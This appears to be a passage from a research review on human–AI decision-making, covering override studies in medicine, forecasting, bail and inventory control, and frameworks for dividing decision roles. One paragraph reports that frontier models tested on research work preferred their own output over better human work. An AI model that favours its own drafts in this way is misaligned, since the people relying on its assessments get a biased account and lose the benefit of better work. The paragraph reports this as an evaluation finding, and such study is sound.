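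The theorem only rules out a guarantee, and averaging may still work well in many real settings. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that make success easier to achieve. If the partners' errors are independent, pooling several judgements can cancel some of the errors, as in a jury vote. If a designer has records of both partners' estimates and the outcomes, they can learn what each disagreement means. With enough records of flights like these, the designer would notice that a split of 90 and 20 always means "on time", and could get all 82 right. The result also depends on how accuracy is measured. When probabilities are scored by squared error, averaging never does worse than the less accurate partner. Whether a similar theorem holds for questions with more than two answers is an open problem.

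The exception for certainty leaves one safe way to collaborate without such records, which is for one partner to decide and the other to step in only to correct obvious errors. This suits broken-leg cases, such as when a controller knows that a runway has closed and can reject a plan that uses it, whatever probability the software attaches to the plan. Intervening less can also produce a higher score. With the 95 per cent machine, someone who catches only ten of the 30 errors but never wrongly overrides raises the score to 960, while the more active person lowered it to 922.

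The guarantee requires complete certainty, not 95 per cent confidence, because a calibrated person is never wrong when completely certain. Real operators are sometimes certain and mistaken, so for them the strategy is a sensible habit, but the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between two partners is weaker confirmation if both rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agreement is very informative. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of the patients who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. Because the disease is rare, a single flag means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease. If their evidence is independent, two flags raise the chance to 83 per cent, which may be enough to start treatment.

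If both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, so that the doctor and the AI always agree, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who treats the flags as independent will believe it is 83 per cent. Economists have found this mistake, called correlation neglect, in experiments where people combine overlapping reports.

Amin and colleagues work out how much it costs when the task is to estimate a number, such as the length of a delay. The person and the AI each draw on a common pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how good each source is but treats the two as independent, which gives these average squared errors:

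- Person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
- Person with AI: 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The τ terms measure the information in the background knowledge (τ₀), the person's clues (τ_H) and the AI's clues (τ_A). If all three equal 1, the person and the AI each have an error of 0.50 alone. Together they have an error of 0.33 if their clues don't overlap, and 0.44 if the person has half of the AI's clues. The gain disappears when the person has three quarters of them, and with complete overlap the error is 0.56, which is worse than either alone.

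When the AI is more accurate, the person can improve on it only if their clues overlap less. If τ_A is 2, the AI alone has an error of 0.33, and the person improves on it only while the overlap is below one third. At that limit, a third of the person's clues are still new to the AI. Someone who allowed perfectly for the overlap could use them to reduce the error to 0.32, but double counting cancels this gain.

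In this model, a person who combines the two sources correctly never does worse with the AI than without it. A person who neglects the correlation can do worse if the AI is weak and more than half of its clues are familiar. If there is any overlap, a sufficiently strong AI does better alone than with such a person. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually outperform collaboration unless people learn to use AI better. They also argue that the overlap stays about the same as models improve, because a stronger model takes more clues from the same accessible pool.

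That argument assumes the AI picks up new clues at random from a fixed pool. A new sensor or access to hospital notes would change the pool, and could leave the person with no private information. The paper contains no measurements of overlap in real work, so it doesn't show how close any profession is to these thresholds. It does give a reason why the separate accuracies of a person and a machine can't predict how accurate they will be together.

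### The "dominance trap" in seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their eight patterns to seven medical studies. In each, clinicians first gave their own diagnosis, then saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. Two studies used a real AI system and five used a simulated one. The last two columns count the overrides that determine whether the team beats the AI.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides |
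|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

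In the four studies where the AI was more accurate, clinicians overrode it wrongly more often than correctly, and the team did worse than the AI alone. In the three where the clinicians were more accurate, the team did better than either alone. None of the seven shows people improving on a more accurate machine, though this has happened elsewhere, as when the physiotherapists corrected an AI's inputs and got better results than they or the AI did alone.

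The counts in Campagner and colleagues' paper suggest that the four failures happened because clinicians kept their own wrong answers, not because of the "dominance trap" the researchers propose, in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it. When only the clinicians were right, they kept their answer in 85 to 91 per cent of cases, so they weren't giving in to the AI. But they also kept their answer in 59 to 84 per cent of the cases where only the AI was right. In the colorectal study, which succeeded, clinicians gave up far more of their right answers, keeping 64 per cent, but they kept only 23 per cent of their wrong ones.

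If the clinicians in the bleeding study had overridden at the colorectal study's rates, they would have made about 310 correct overrides and 239 wrong ones, enough to beat an AI that was ten points more accurate than they were. The tasks, people and AI differed between the studies, so the colorectal results don't show that the clinicians in the bleeding study could have done this. Some of them may also have been reluctant to change their diagnosis because they had to commit to one before seeing the AI's answer. To find out whether a stronger AI discourages correction, an experimenter would have to vary its accuracy while keeping the cases and clinicians the same.

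In the X-ray study, the clinicians sometimes changed an answer that they and the AI had agreed on. Ten of these changes corrected an error and 16 replaced a right answer, a net loss of six. The overrides gained 36, so the team still gained overall. The size of the gain is very uncertain because the study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

### Testing whether experts have private information

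The clinicians may have had useful information that the machine lacked, even though their overrides were poor. A person with such information can still make less accurate decisions than a machine if they use it crudely or inconsistently.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome is the sum of two factors, X and U, plus chance. An algorithm receives only X but uses it precisely. An expert sees both factors, but notices only whether each is high or low, and is inconsistent from day to day. The algorithm can be much more accurate than the expert, even though the expert's judgement contains information about U that no algorithm limited to X could supply. Comparing the accuracy of expert and algorithm can't distinguish this expert from one who sees only X.

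Their test looks for information beyond X. In statistical terms, it checks whether the expert's judgement and the outcome are independent once X is known. It works as follows:

1. Find pairs of past cases whose recorded data are identical, or nearly so.
2. Count the expert's errors in these cases.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions, then count the errors again.
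4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

Suppose two patients have identical records, and the doctor admits one and sends the other home. If the doctor used only what is in the records, the choice is unrelated to which patient needs treatment. Swapping the two decisions would then remove errors about as often as it adds them. If swapping nearly always adds errors, the doctor must have noticed something that isn't in the records.

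Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates a patient's risk from nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The doctors admitted 86 per cent of the patients, although only about 42 per cent turned out to need it, and 55 per cent of their decisions were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 per cent of the time. It would have caught 98 per cent of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99 per cent for the doctors.

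The doctors nevertheless passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. It made no difference in the remaining pairs because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. None of 1,000 shuffled versions did as well as the real decisions. The extra information may include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. Doctors can ask about this, but the score does not include it.

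The result applies only to algorithms restricted to those nine facts. A model that also used the patient's notes might find the same information. The test doesn't measure how useful the information is, and it needs closely matching cases, which are hard to find when the data include hundreds of variables. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, which is false for many decisions because people usually make them to change the outcome.

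In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to such decisions. They studied advisers at Georgia State University who supported students using software that flagged those at risk. The advisers recorded 5,269 meetings and chose from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a timetable or recommending career counselling. For five of the 20, the advisers' choices were related to students' later grades or persistence in a way that the recorded data couldn't explain. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the interventions were plausibly based on outside information. In their notes, the advisers mentioned money problems, career plans and personal circumstances.

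But passing this version of the test does not prove expertise. For example, an adviser might recommend career counselling mainly to students who seem motivated in conversation, and those students would do well afterwards even if the counselling had no effect. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of past decisions alone can't show whether someone who passes has expertise.

A person has a better chance of improving on a more accurate machine when the task is pure prediction. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) checked whether experts' judgement could distinguish between cases within groups that an algorithm can't tell apart. They found that algorithms often did better than people on average, but that human judgement could still improve the predictions in particular groups, and that a designer can identify these groups before the outcome is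 known.

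## Where do people add value in real work?

On average, overrides in real work tend to make results worse or only slightly better. But they clearly help for certain products, for certain kinds of correction, and when made by a minority of operators.

The merchants, planners and judges in field studies do the job for a living, unlike most participants in laboratory experiments. The algorithms they worked with were simple by the standards of 2026, which left more errors to catch. Even so, overrides improve results overall only if the gains from correct ones exceed the losses from wrong ones.

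### Which corrections helped

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, used a field experiment run by a car-parts retailer to measure how profit changed when merchants could override a data-driven stocking tool. Overall, the overrides lowered profitability by 5.77 per cent. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining ones.

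A likely reason is that a new product has a short sales record. A part for a ten-year-old car has sold steadily for years, so a merchant who disagrees with the tool is probably reacting to random changes in sales. With a part for a recent model, the merchant may know that many of those cars are about to need their first repair. The split by product stage doesn't prove this explanation, because merchants may just be better than the tool at projecting a rising trend. Either way, a retailer knows a product's stage before anyone places an order, so it could allow overrides only for growing products.

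Whether demand planners improved a forecast depended on the size and direction of their correction. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer, all based in Britain. Software produced each forecast by a simple statistical method, usually a form of exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight. Planners then met to discuss promotions, customers and the weather, and changed the forecasts they disagreed with. The companies kept both versions, so the researchers could compare each with actual sales.

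The table gives the errors from an earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), which used data from 2003 to 2005. An error of 20 per cent means the forecast missed actual sales by a fifth.

| Forecasts that planners changed | Number | Average error, before and after | Median error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
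| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

Downward changes helped in every comparison. At the three manufacturers, upward changes reduced the median error but raised the average error, so some must have gone badly wrong. About a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 units and actual sales are 580. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, blame optimism, including the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing.

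The measure also exaggerates the contrast. A forecast of 300 units is wrong by 200 per cent if the product sells 100, but a forecast of 100 is wrong by only 67 per cent if it sells 300. Upward changes can therefore produce much larger percentage errors than downward ones. A low forecast may also lead a company to hold too little stock, which limits sales and makes the forecast look more accurate than it was.

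Large changes were more reliable than small ones. When the manufacturers' planners made a smaller-than-usual upward change, they chose the right direction 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. They were right 74 per cent of the time for larger upward changes, 63 per cent for small downward changes and 79 per cent for large downward changes. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that a large change takes nerve, because senior managers will notice if it fails, so planners make one only when they have good information. They think many small changes only show that the planner is still doing the job.

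Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the manufacturers' changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, and that banning upward changes would have increased the gain to more than 20. The 3.6 is an average over all 7,405 changed forecasts, but the larger figure appears to be an average over the downward changes alone. Averaged over all the changed forecasts, the ban would have reduced the error by about nine points. That is still more than twice what the planners achieved, although the companies would have had to ignore promotions that did raise sales.

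Later evidence also shows modest gains on average. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products.

### The one judge in ten

The figures for merchants and planners average over people as well as products, so they can't show whether some individuals consistently do better than the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines this among bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law they may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

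From 2016 to early 2020, the judges saw a risk score that added up points for facts such as age at first arrest and previous convictions. The software converted the points into two ratings from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct, and recommended release or detention. This simple score predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

A judge may override the score because they want to release more or fewer people, and such overrides don't show how well the judge predicts. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or face a new arrest. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have led to 12 such cases, the judge's overrides added two cases.

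Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers could estimate this because defendants were assigned to judges more or less at random. The defendants a strict judge detained therefore resemble some of those a lenient judge released, and the court knows what the released defendants did. With no assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, but several methods of estimation gave similar results.

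On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the score, while the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

These better judges did not override the score less often than the other judges, and they overrode it for defendants with similar records. They also resembled the other judges in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience. The only clear difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court would therefore struggle to identify them without records of how their decisions turned out.

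The difference seems to come from what the judges knew. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions using only the data available to the risk score. If a judge does better than their own imitation, they must have added something useful to those data. The better judges outperformed their imitations, but the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so what the weaker judges added was mostly noise. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, none of which the score included, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

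The weaker judges also reacted to events that had little to do with the defendant. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings from the officers who had prepared the report.

The better judges' advantage may come partly from how they released people, not only from more accurate prediction. They more often set conditions such as drug treatment or counselling, while the weaker judges more often demanded money. If treatment itself prevents misconduct, a more accurate score could not reproduce that part of their advantage.

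### Adding a language model

Each of these workers was correcting a fairly simple algorithm. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people still help when a language model has already corrected the algorithm's answer. This was a classroom experiment with 69 participants, not real work, but the games used real sales data from the clothing company H&M.

In each game, a participant repeatedly ordered stock of one product without knowing future demand. They earned money on each sale and paid to store unsold stock. A standard operations-research algorithm estimated demand from past sales and calculated a target stock level. It then subtracted the stock already available or on its way, and capped the order size. The algorithm assumed demand would stay stable and every order would arrive on time.

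Each participant was due to play three games, each with a different, randomly assigned division of work. Participants completed 187 games in all. The scores below give profit as a share of what a company would earn if it met all demand and had no stock left over.

| Who decided the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, after seeing the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
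| Person, after seeing the algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| Person, after seeing the advice of both | 0.534 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

The best results came from a chain in which the language model received the algorithm's advice, then recommended an order and explained it, and a person decided. This chain scored 10.2 per cent more than the better of two benchmarks, which were people with only the algorithm's advice and the language model with no person. The team achieved synergy by that comparison, but nobody played without an algorithm's help, including the people in the "human" benchmark.

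In 1,320 tests without people, Baek and colleagues also tried having the language model estimate demand and the algorithm calculate the order. When delivery times were fixed, this arrangement did better than having the model make the final decision. The classroom experiment did not include this arrangement as a benchmark, so the 10 per cent may overstate the gain over the best automated system for some games.

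The gain also varied between games. A stricter benchmark is the better of each person's own likely score and the model's. Against that benchmark, the average gain was clear in only one of the three games, close to zero in another and uncertain in the third. Nobody played the same game under two arrangements, so the researchers could not observe who benefited, but they could calculate a minimum. For example, if 70 per cent of people would score below some level on the stricter benchmark, and only 40 per cent score below it with the full chain, at least 30 per cent must have gained. The calculated minimum ranged from 30 to 60 per cent, depending on the game, although the estimates are imprecise.

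People changed the model's orders most after sudden jumps in demand. In a game about blazers, they ordered less in summer and more towards autumn. In another game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as on their way, so it ordered too little. The language model sometimes detected the problem and sometimes followed the algorithm's advice. When it followed the advice, people often corrected it.

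Language models can make the same kinds of corrections. In the tests without people, when delivery times were random and some orders got lost, the algorithm scored 0.154 alone and 0.385 when a language model made the final decision. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and models reason in similar ways here but make different mistakes. That suggests people will have less to correct as models improve. The tests used Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, which newer models have since overtaken.

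Participants added nothing measurable when they could only offer guidance every four periods. The score in that condition was 0.464, slightly below the model's score without a person. People in this experiment helped by changing particular orders when something had gone wrong.

### What the strongest models still leave to people

No field study has yet measured the value of overrides alongside the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI, which gives models tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which they grade by the standards they apply to human work. In October 2026, the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

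In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

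These weaknesses suggest a role for someone who reads a draft, says which result matters and sends the rest back. A model would be a poor substitute if it tends to choose its own draft over a person's. But Hong measured what the models did alone, so the results show where a person might help but not how much. The clinicians who overrode medical AI systems also had errors to catch, but in four of seven studies they made more errors than they corrected.

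The gap may also close quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent in November, the same as its predecessor in October, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, up 17 points from Fable 5.1. But some of the remaining shortfall may come from context that employees have and the models don't, such as what Epoch has already tried or what its readers care about.

Software development provides rougher evidence. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure measures how often people take part, but not how much they improve the code. It doesn't distinguish a programmer who supplies an unwritten requirement or rejects a feature that users don't need from one who presses a key to continue.

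### Private information, changed conditions and goals

People can improve on an algorithm because they have private information, because they notice that conditions have changed, or because they set or correct its goal. The evidence is strongest for private information. Angelova and colleagues separated judges' use of private information from their use of recorded data, and found that the private information helped the better judges. The emergency doctors who treated patients with bleeding also used information that the standard formula lacked. The planners' large corrections suggest that they had private information too, but this evidence is less direct because the size of a correction is only a rough sign of how much the planner knew.

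A court could start recording some of this private information, such as mental health and financial resources, which could then be included in the score. Methods exist for collecting such information from operators in a usable form. Until someone collects it, the judge or planner has to decide how much it matters, and most of the judges weighed it badly.

The evidence that people notice changed conditions is more mixed. The inventory experiment provides the most direct support, because Baek and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random and could see when people departed from the model's advice. The merchants' success with growing products is also consistent with people noticing changes, but private information would explain that success equally well.

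The demand planners missed many changes in sales. When the manufacturers' planners left the software's forecast alone, its average error was 60.5 per cent, whereas repeating the previous month's sales would have produced an average error of 37.5 per cent. The software did better for the typical product, with a median error of 13.6 per cent against 22.2 per cent. Its average error was high because the planners let through badly wrong forecasts for a small number of products, probably including some whose sales had just changed.

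Planners also saw changes that weren't there. Fildes and Goodwin watched them study the latest movement in a sales graph closely, ignore earlier data, and find explanations for swings that were probably random. Some planners fitted the software's methods to only six months of sales, which made its forecasts worse before anyone corrected them. An algorithm that detects shifts in demand could therefore take over part of this work, as the language models did in the inventory tests.

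Correcting the goal is the way of adding value with the least evidence behind it, partly because most studies fix the goal in advance. A researcher who scores every override by profit or forecast error can't credit someone who had good reason to pursue something else. For example, the retailer's planners doubled the average error when they raised forecasts, but Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners often weren't trying to predict the most likely sales. They wanted to know how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, so they might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550.

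They were right that the shop needed a different number from the software's. But they had never decided what risk of running out was acceptable, or checked whether their changes led to too much or too little stock. Other managers could also mistake the adjusted number for a sales forecast. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely demand first, then allowing for the costs of over- and under-forecasting.

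Once someone has stated those costs, an algorithm may apply them more consistently than a language model. Baek and colleagues varied the cost of a lost sale relative to the cost of storing an unsold item. The algorithm had stock left over in 47 per cent of periods when the two costs were equal; when a lost sale cost nineteen times as much, it ordered more and had stock left over in 60 per cent. When Gemini 3 Flash decided alone, the figure rose only from 74 to 76 per cent. In the bail study, the law had already set the goal. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, so disagreement about which misconduct matters most is unlikely to explain why most judges did worse than the score.

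## Which parts of a decision should the person do?

The available experiments favour having the machine gather information and produce many of the options, while the person limits the search, compares the options and makes the choice. However, most of these experiments are small. A person who formally makes the choice may also lack the time or information to make it well.

The merchants, planners and judges in the field studies all worked in much the same way, accepting or changing an algorithm's answer. Cummings and Bruni's three roles provide a way to describe and compare other arrangements.

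### From raw data to a final choice

Cummings and Bruni took the four-stage model of automation and merged its two middle stages, analysis and selection, into one decision-making process with several steps. In the storm, it would run as follows, where each step may fall to the controller, the software or both:

1. Collect the data, such as each aircraft's position and remaining fuel.
2. Analyse the data to get pieces of a solution, such as the airports each aircraft can reach.
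3. Evaluate the pieces, and go back for more data or another analysis if necessary. This step involves smaller decisions, such as whether to rule out an airport.
4. Combine the remaining pieces into one or more complete plans.
5. Select one plan, or none.
6. Veto the selected plan or let it stand. After a veto the process starts again; otherwise the plan goes to the pilots.

The generator handles steps 2 to 4 and the decider steps 5 and 6. The moderator keeps the process moving, for example by prompting for a decision when time is short. Cummings and Bruni score each role from 2 (human) to −2 (machine) and write the scores in the order moderator, generator, decider.

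| Score | Moderator or generator | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The person alone | The person decides, and the machine has no veto |
| 1 | Both, but mostly the person | Either can decide, but only the person has a veto |
| 0 | Both equally | Either can decide, and both have a veto |
| −1 | Both, but mostly the machine | Either can decide, but only the machine has a veto |
| −2 | The machine alone | The machine decides, and the person has no veto |

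These scores distinguish the two control rooms, which are both at level 5 on the ten-level scale. The generator score is −2 where the controller only presses "approve" and about 0 where the controller limits arrivals at one airport and moves two aircraft by hand. The decider score is 2 in both rooms.

Cummings and Bruni give the example of a route planner scored (2, 1, 2). The operator chooses the start, the destination and every point in between, keeping clear of hazards and restricted zones. The software checks the fuel and warns of any violation.

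Cummings and Bruni's other example is the Patriot missile defence system, scored (−2, −2, 1). The system detects a target, works out a response and tells the operator, who has about 15 seconds to veto it before the system fires. Nominally, the operator has more authority than the machine. But Patriot batteries have killed three NATO airmen because operators could not tell within 15 seconds that the targets were friendly aircraft. Cummings and Bruni would let the machine keep setting the pace, since an incoming missile leaves little time. But they would have the operator help work out the response, and the system would fire only if the operator decided it should.

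The scheme predates coding agents, but it can be applied to one. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent must get permission before it changes a file or runs a command. The agent chooses the order of work, though the programmer can interrupt, so the moderator score is about −1. The programmer describes the bug and may rule out some fixes, but the agent writes the code, so the generator score is also about −1. The programmer approves every change, so the decider score is 2. If the programmer then tells the agent to stop asking and only watches, the decider score drops to 1 and the arrangement starts to resemble the Patriot's.

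In this example, the decider score of 2 covers only the final step. Before the agent first asks for permission, it has settled many smaller questions, such as which file contains the fault and whether to repair the cause or the symptom. The scores also don't measure how independently the machine works out its share of the task, which *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) puts on a separate scale. Two diagnostic programs may take over the same share of a doctor's work, but one that learns from earlier diagnoses will be harder to predict than one with fixed rules.

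### The Navy experiment

Cummings and Bruni used their scheme to interpret an experiment in which 20 US Navy personnel matched a set of missions with Tomahawk missiles aboard ships and submarines. All 20 were potential users of a tool for this task. The person was moderator and decider with all three interfaces, so only the generator score changed.

| Interface | How the plan came about | Scores |
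|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator matched missiles to missions by hand, while the software sorted data and flagged incompatible pairs | (2, 1, 2) |
| 2 | The operator could work by hand, or choose and rank search criteria, run an automatic search and edit the result | (2, 0, 2) |
| 3 | The software searched on a smaller choice of criteria, and the operator explored the finished plan through graphics | (2, −1, 2) |

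Operators did significantly worse with interface 3, where the machine led, than with interface 1 (p = 0.011) or interface 2 (p = 0.031). Interfaces 1 and 2 did not differ significantly (p = 0.119), but the experiment was too small for this to show that they were equally good. If the p-values weren't already corrected for making three comparisons, a simple correction would leave only the difference between interfaces 1 and 3 significant.

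Cummings and Bruni attribute the result to the generator role because the other two scores stayed the same. But interface 3 also replaced the data tables with graphics, so operators may have done worse because they could no longer check the plan against the raw data. Cummings and Bruni acknowledge that display design and trust probably affected the results. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to give all three groups the same display and vary only who produces the plan. Scoring the software's plans with no operator would also help, because comparing the interfaces can't show whether any team did better than the software alone.

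A later paper by the same researchers, *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems* (Cummings and Bruni, 2010), is more cautious. It compared three versions of a mission-planning system, apparently the same three, on several measures and found that none was clearly best overall. It concluded that the choice should depend on each version's advantages and disadvantages, including workload as well as performance. The experiment therefore gives some reason to keep the operator involved in producing the plan, but it can't support a general rule.

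### Automating the choice of action

A broader set of experiments points to a boundary between analysing information and choosing what to do. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. At a higher degree, the machine did more of the work at one stage or also took over a later stage.

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions and measured how well the rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if more automation always goes with a better result and −1 if it always goes with a worse one. Tau averaged 0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance after the automation had broken down and people had to take over (nine experiments). With more automation, people also tended to report less workload and to have less situation awareness.

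The trade-off was steeper in the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. Tau rose to 0.68 for routine work and fell to −0.90 after a breakdown. In the storm, software that shows which airports each aircraft can reach only analyses information, while software that proposes a complete plan also selects an action. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose an action themselves stay better prepared to take over, much as people remember words better when they produce them than when they read them. They recommend keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever having to take over would be a serious concern.

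The boundary is less certain than the figure of −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and most of the 18 experiments used students. A ranking also discards the size of each effect, so a small difference counts as much as a large one. The failures were complete breakdowns, so the operator at least knew the software had stopped. An operator given a plausible plan based on an outdated report would have no such warning.

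A flight simulation experiment supports keeping people at the final step. In one condition of *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified targets while pilots kept control of weapon release. These pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation. The paper recommends this division only for performance reasons, not for any moral case for leaving the use of weapons to a person.

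Neither finding rules out having a machine propose actions. Routine performance improved when it did, and in many jobs routine performance is nearly all that matters. A shop whose stock software fails once a year can get through an afternoon of clumsy manual ordering, but a comparable lapse in air traffic control would be unacceptable.

### Who should judge first?

Seeing the machine's answer first can influence a person's decision, even when the final choice is theirs. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which an early figure or suggestion pulls the final judgment towards it. One remedy is to make the person commit to an answer before seeing the machine's.

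*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this remedy with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with each X-ray. The other eight first recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own.

| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
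|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Right when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Right when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Right overall | 91% | 90% |

*On findings about which radiologists seldom disagree.

The radiologists who saw the AI's answers immediately followed them more, whether the answers were right or wrong, so the benefit and harm largely cancelled out. This anchoring was weak for life-threatening findings, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over them.

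Committing first brought a different problem. The eight radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, or 5 per cent of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. They avoided the AI's errors mostly by ignoring it, even though it was more accurate than they were. This fits the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, in which clinicians who had already given a diagnosis often kept a wrong one. Committing first added no measurable time, as both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image.

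Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because only 7 per cent of the possible findings were present. Someone who marked every finding absent would have been right 93 per cent of the time, more than either group. It is more useful to compare how often a reported finding was really there, which was 42 per cent for radiologists who saw the AI's output at once, 39 per cent for those who committed to an answer first and 52 per cent for the AI alone. With so few radiologists, the difference between 42 and 39 could easily be chance.

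*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested another way of handling disagreement. Seventy clinicians worked on diagnoses with a language model, which gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Once both had made their own assessments, the model wrote a synthesis that listed where they agreed and disagreed, with comments. Everett and colleagues report 85 per cent accuracy when the model went first and 82 per cent when it went second, against 75 per cent for clinicians with their usual resources.

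The order mattered little compared with the gain from either arrangement. A written account of a disagreement may be harder to ignore than the red triangle that the radiologists' screen showed beside findings the AI had flagged. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in their tasks, their participants and the strength of their AI. The gain over usual resources is augmentation, so it doesn't show that clinicians using the model did better than the model alone.

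There are other options besides "person first" and "machine first". *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) notes that researchers and journalists usually assume that a user reads the AI's recommendation before deciding. A user could instead solve the case and consult the AI only when unsure, or accept the AI's answer when the AI is confident and otherwise work independently before looking at its advice. These patterns save effort, but they rely on the person's or the AI's confidence being low when their answer is likely to be wrong.

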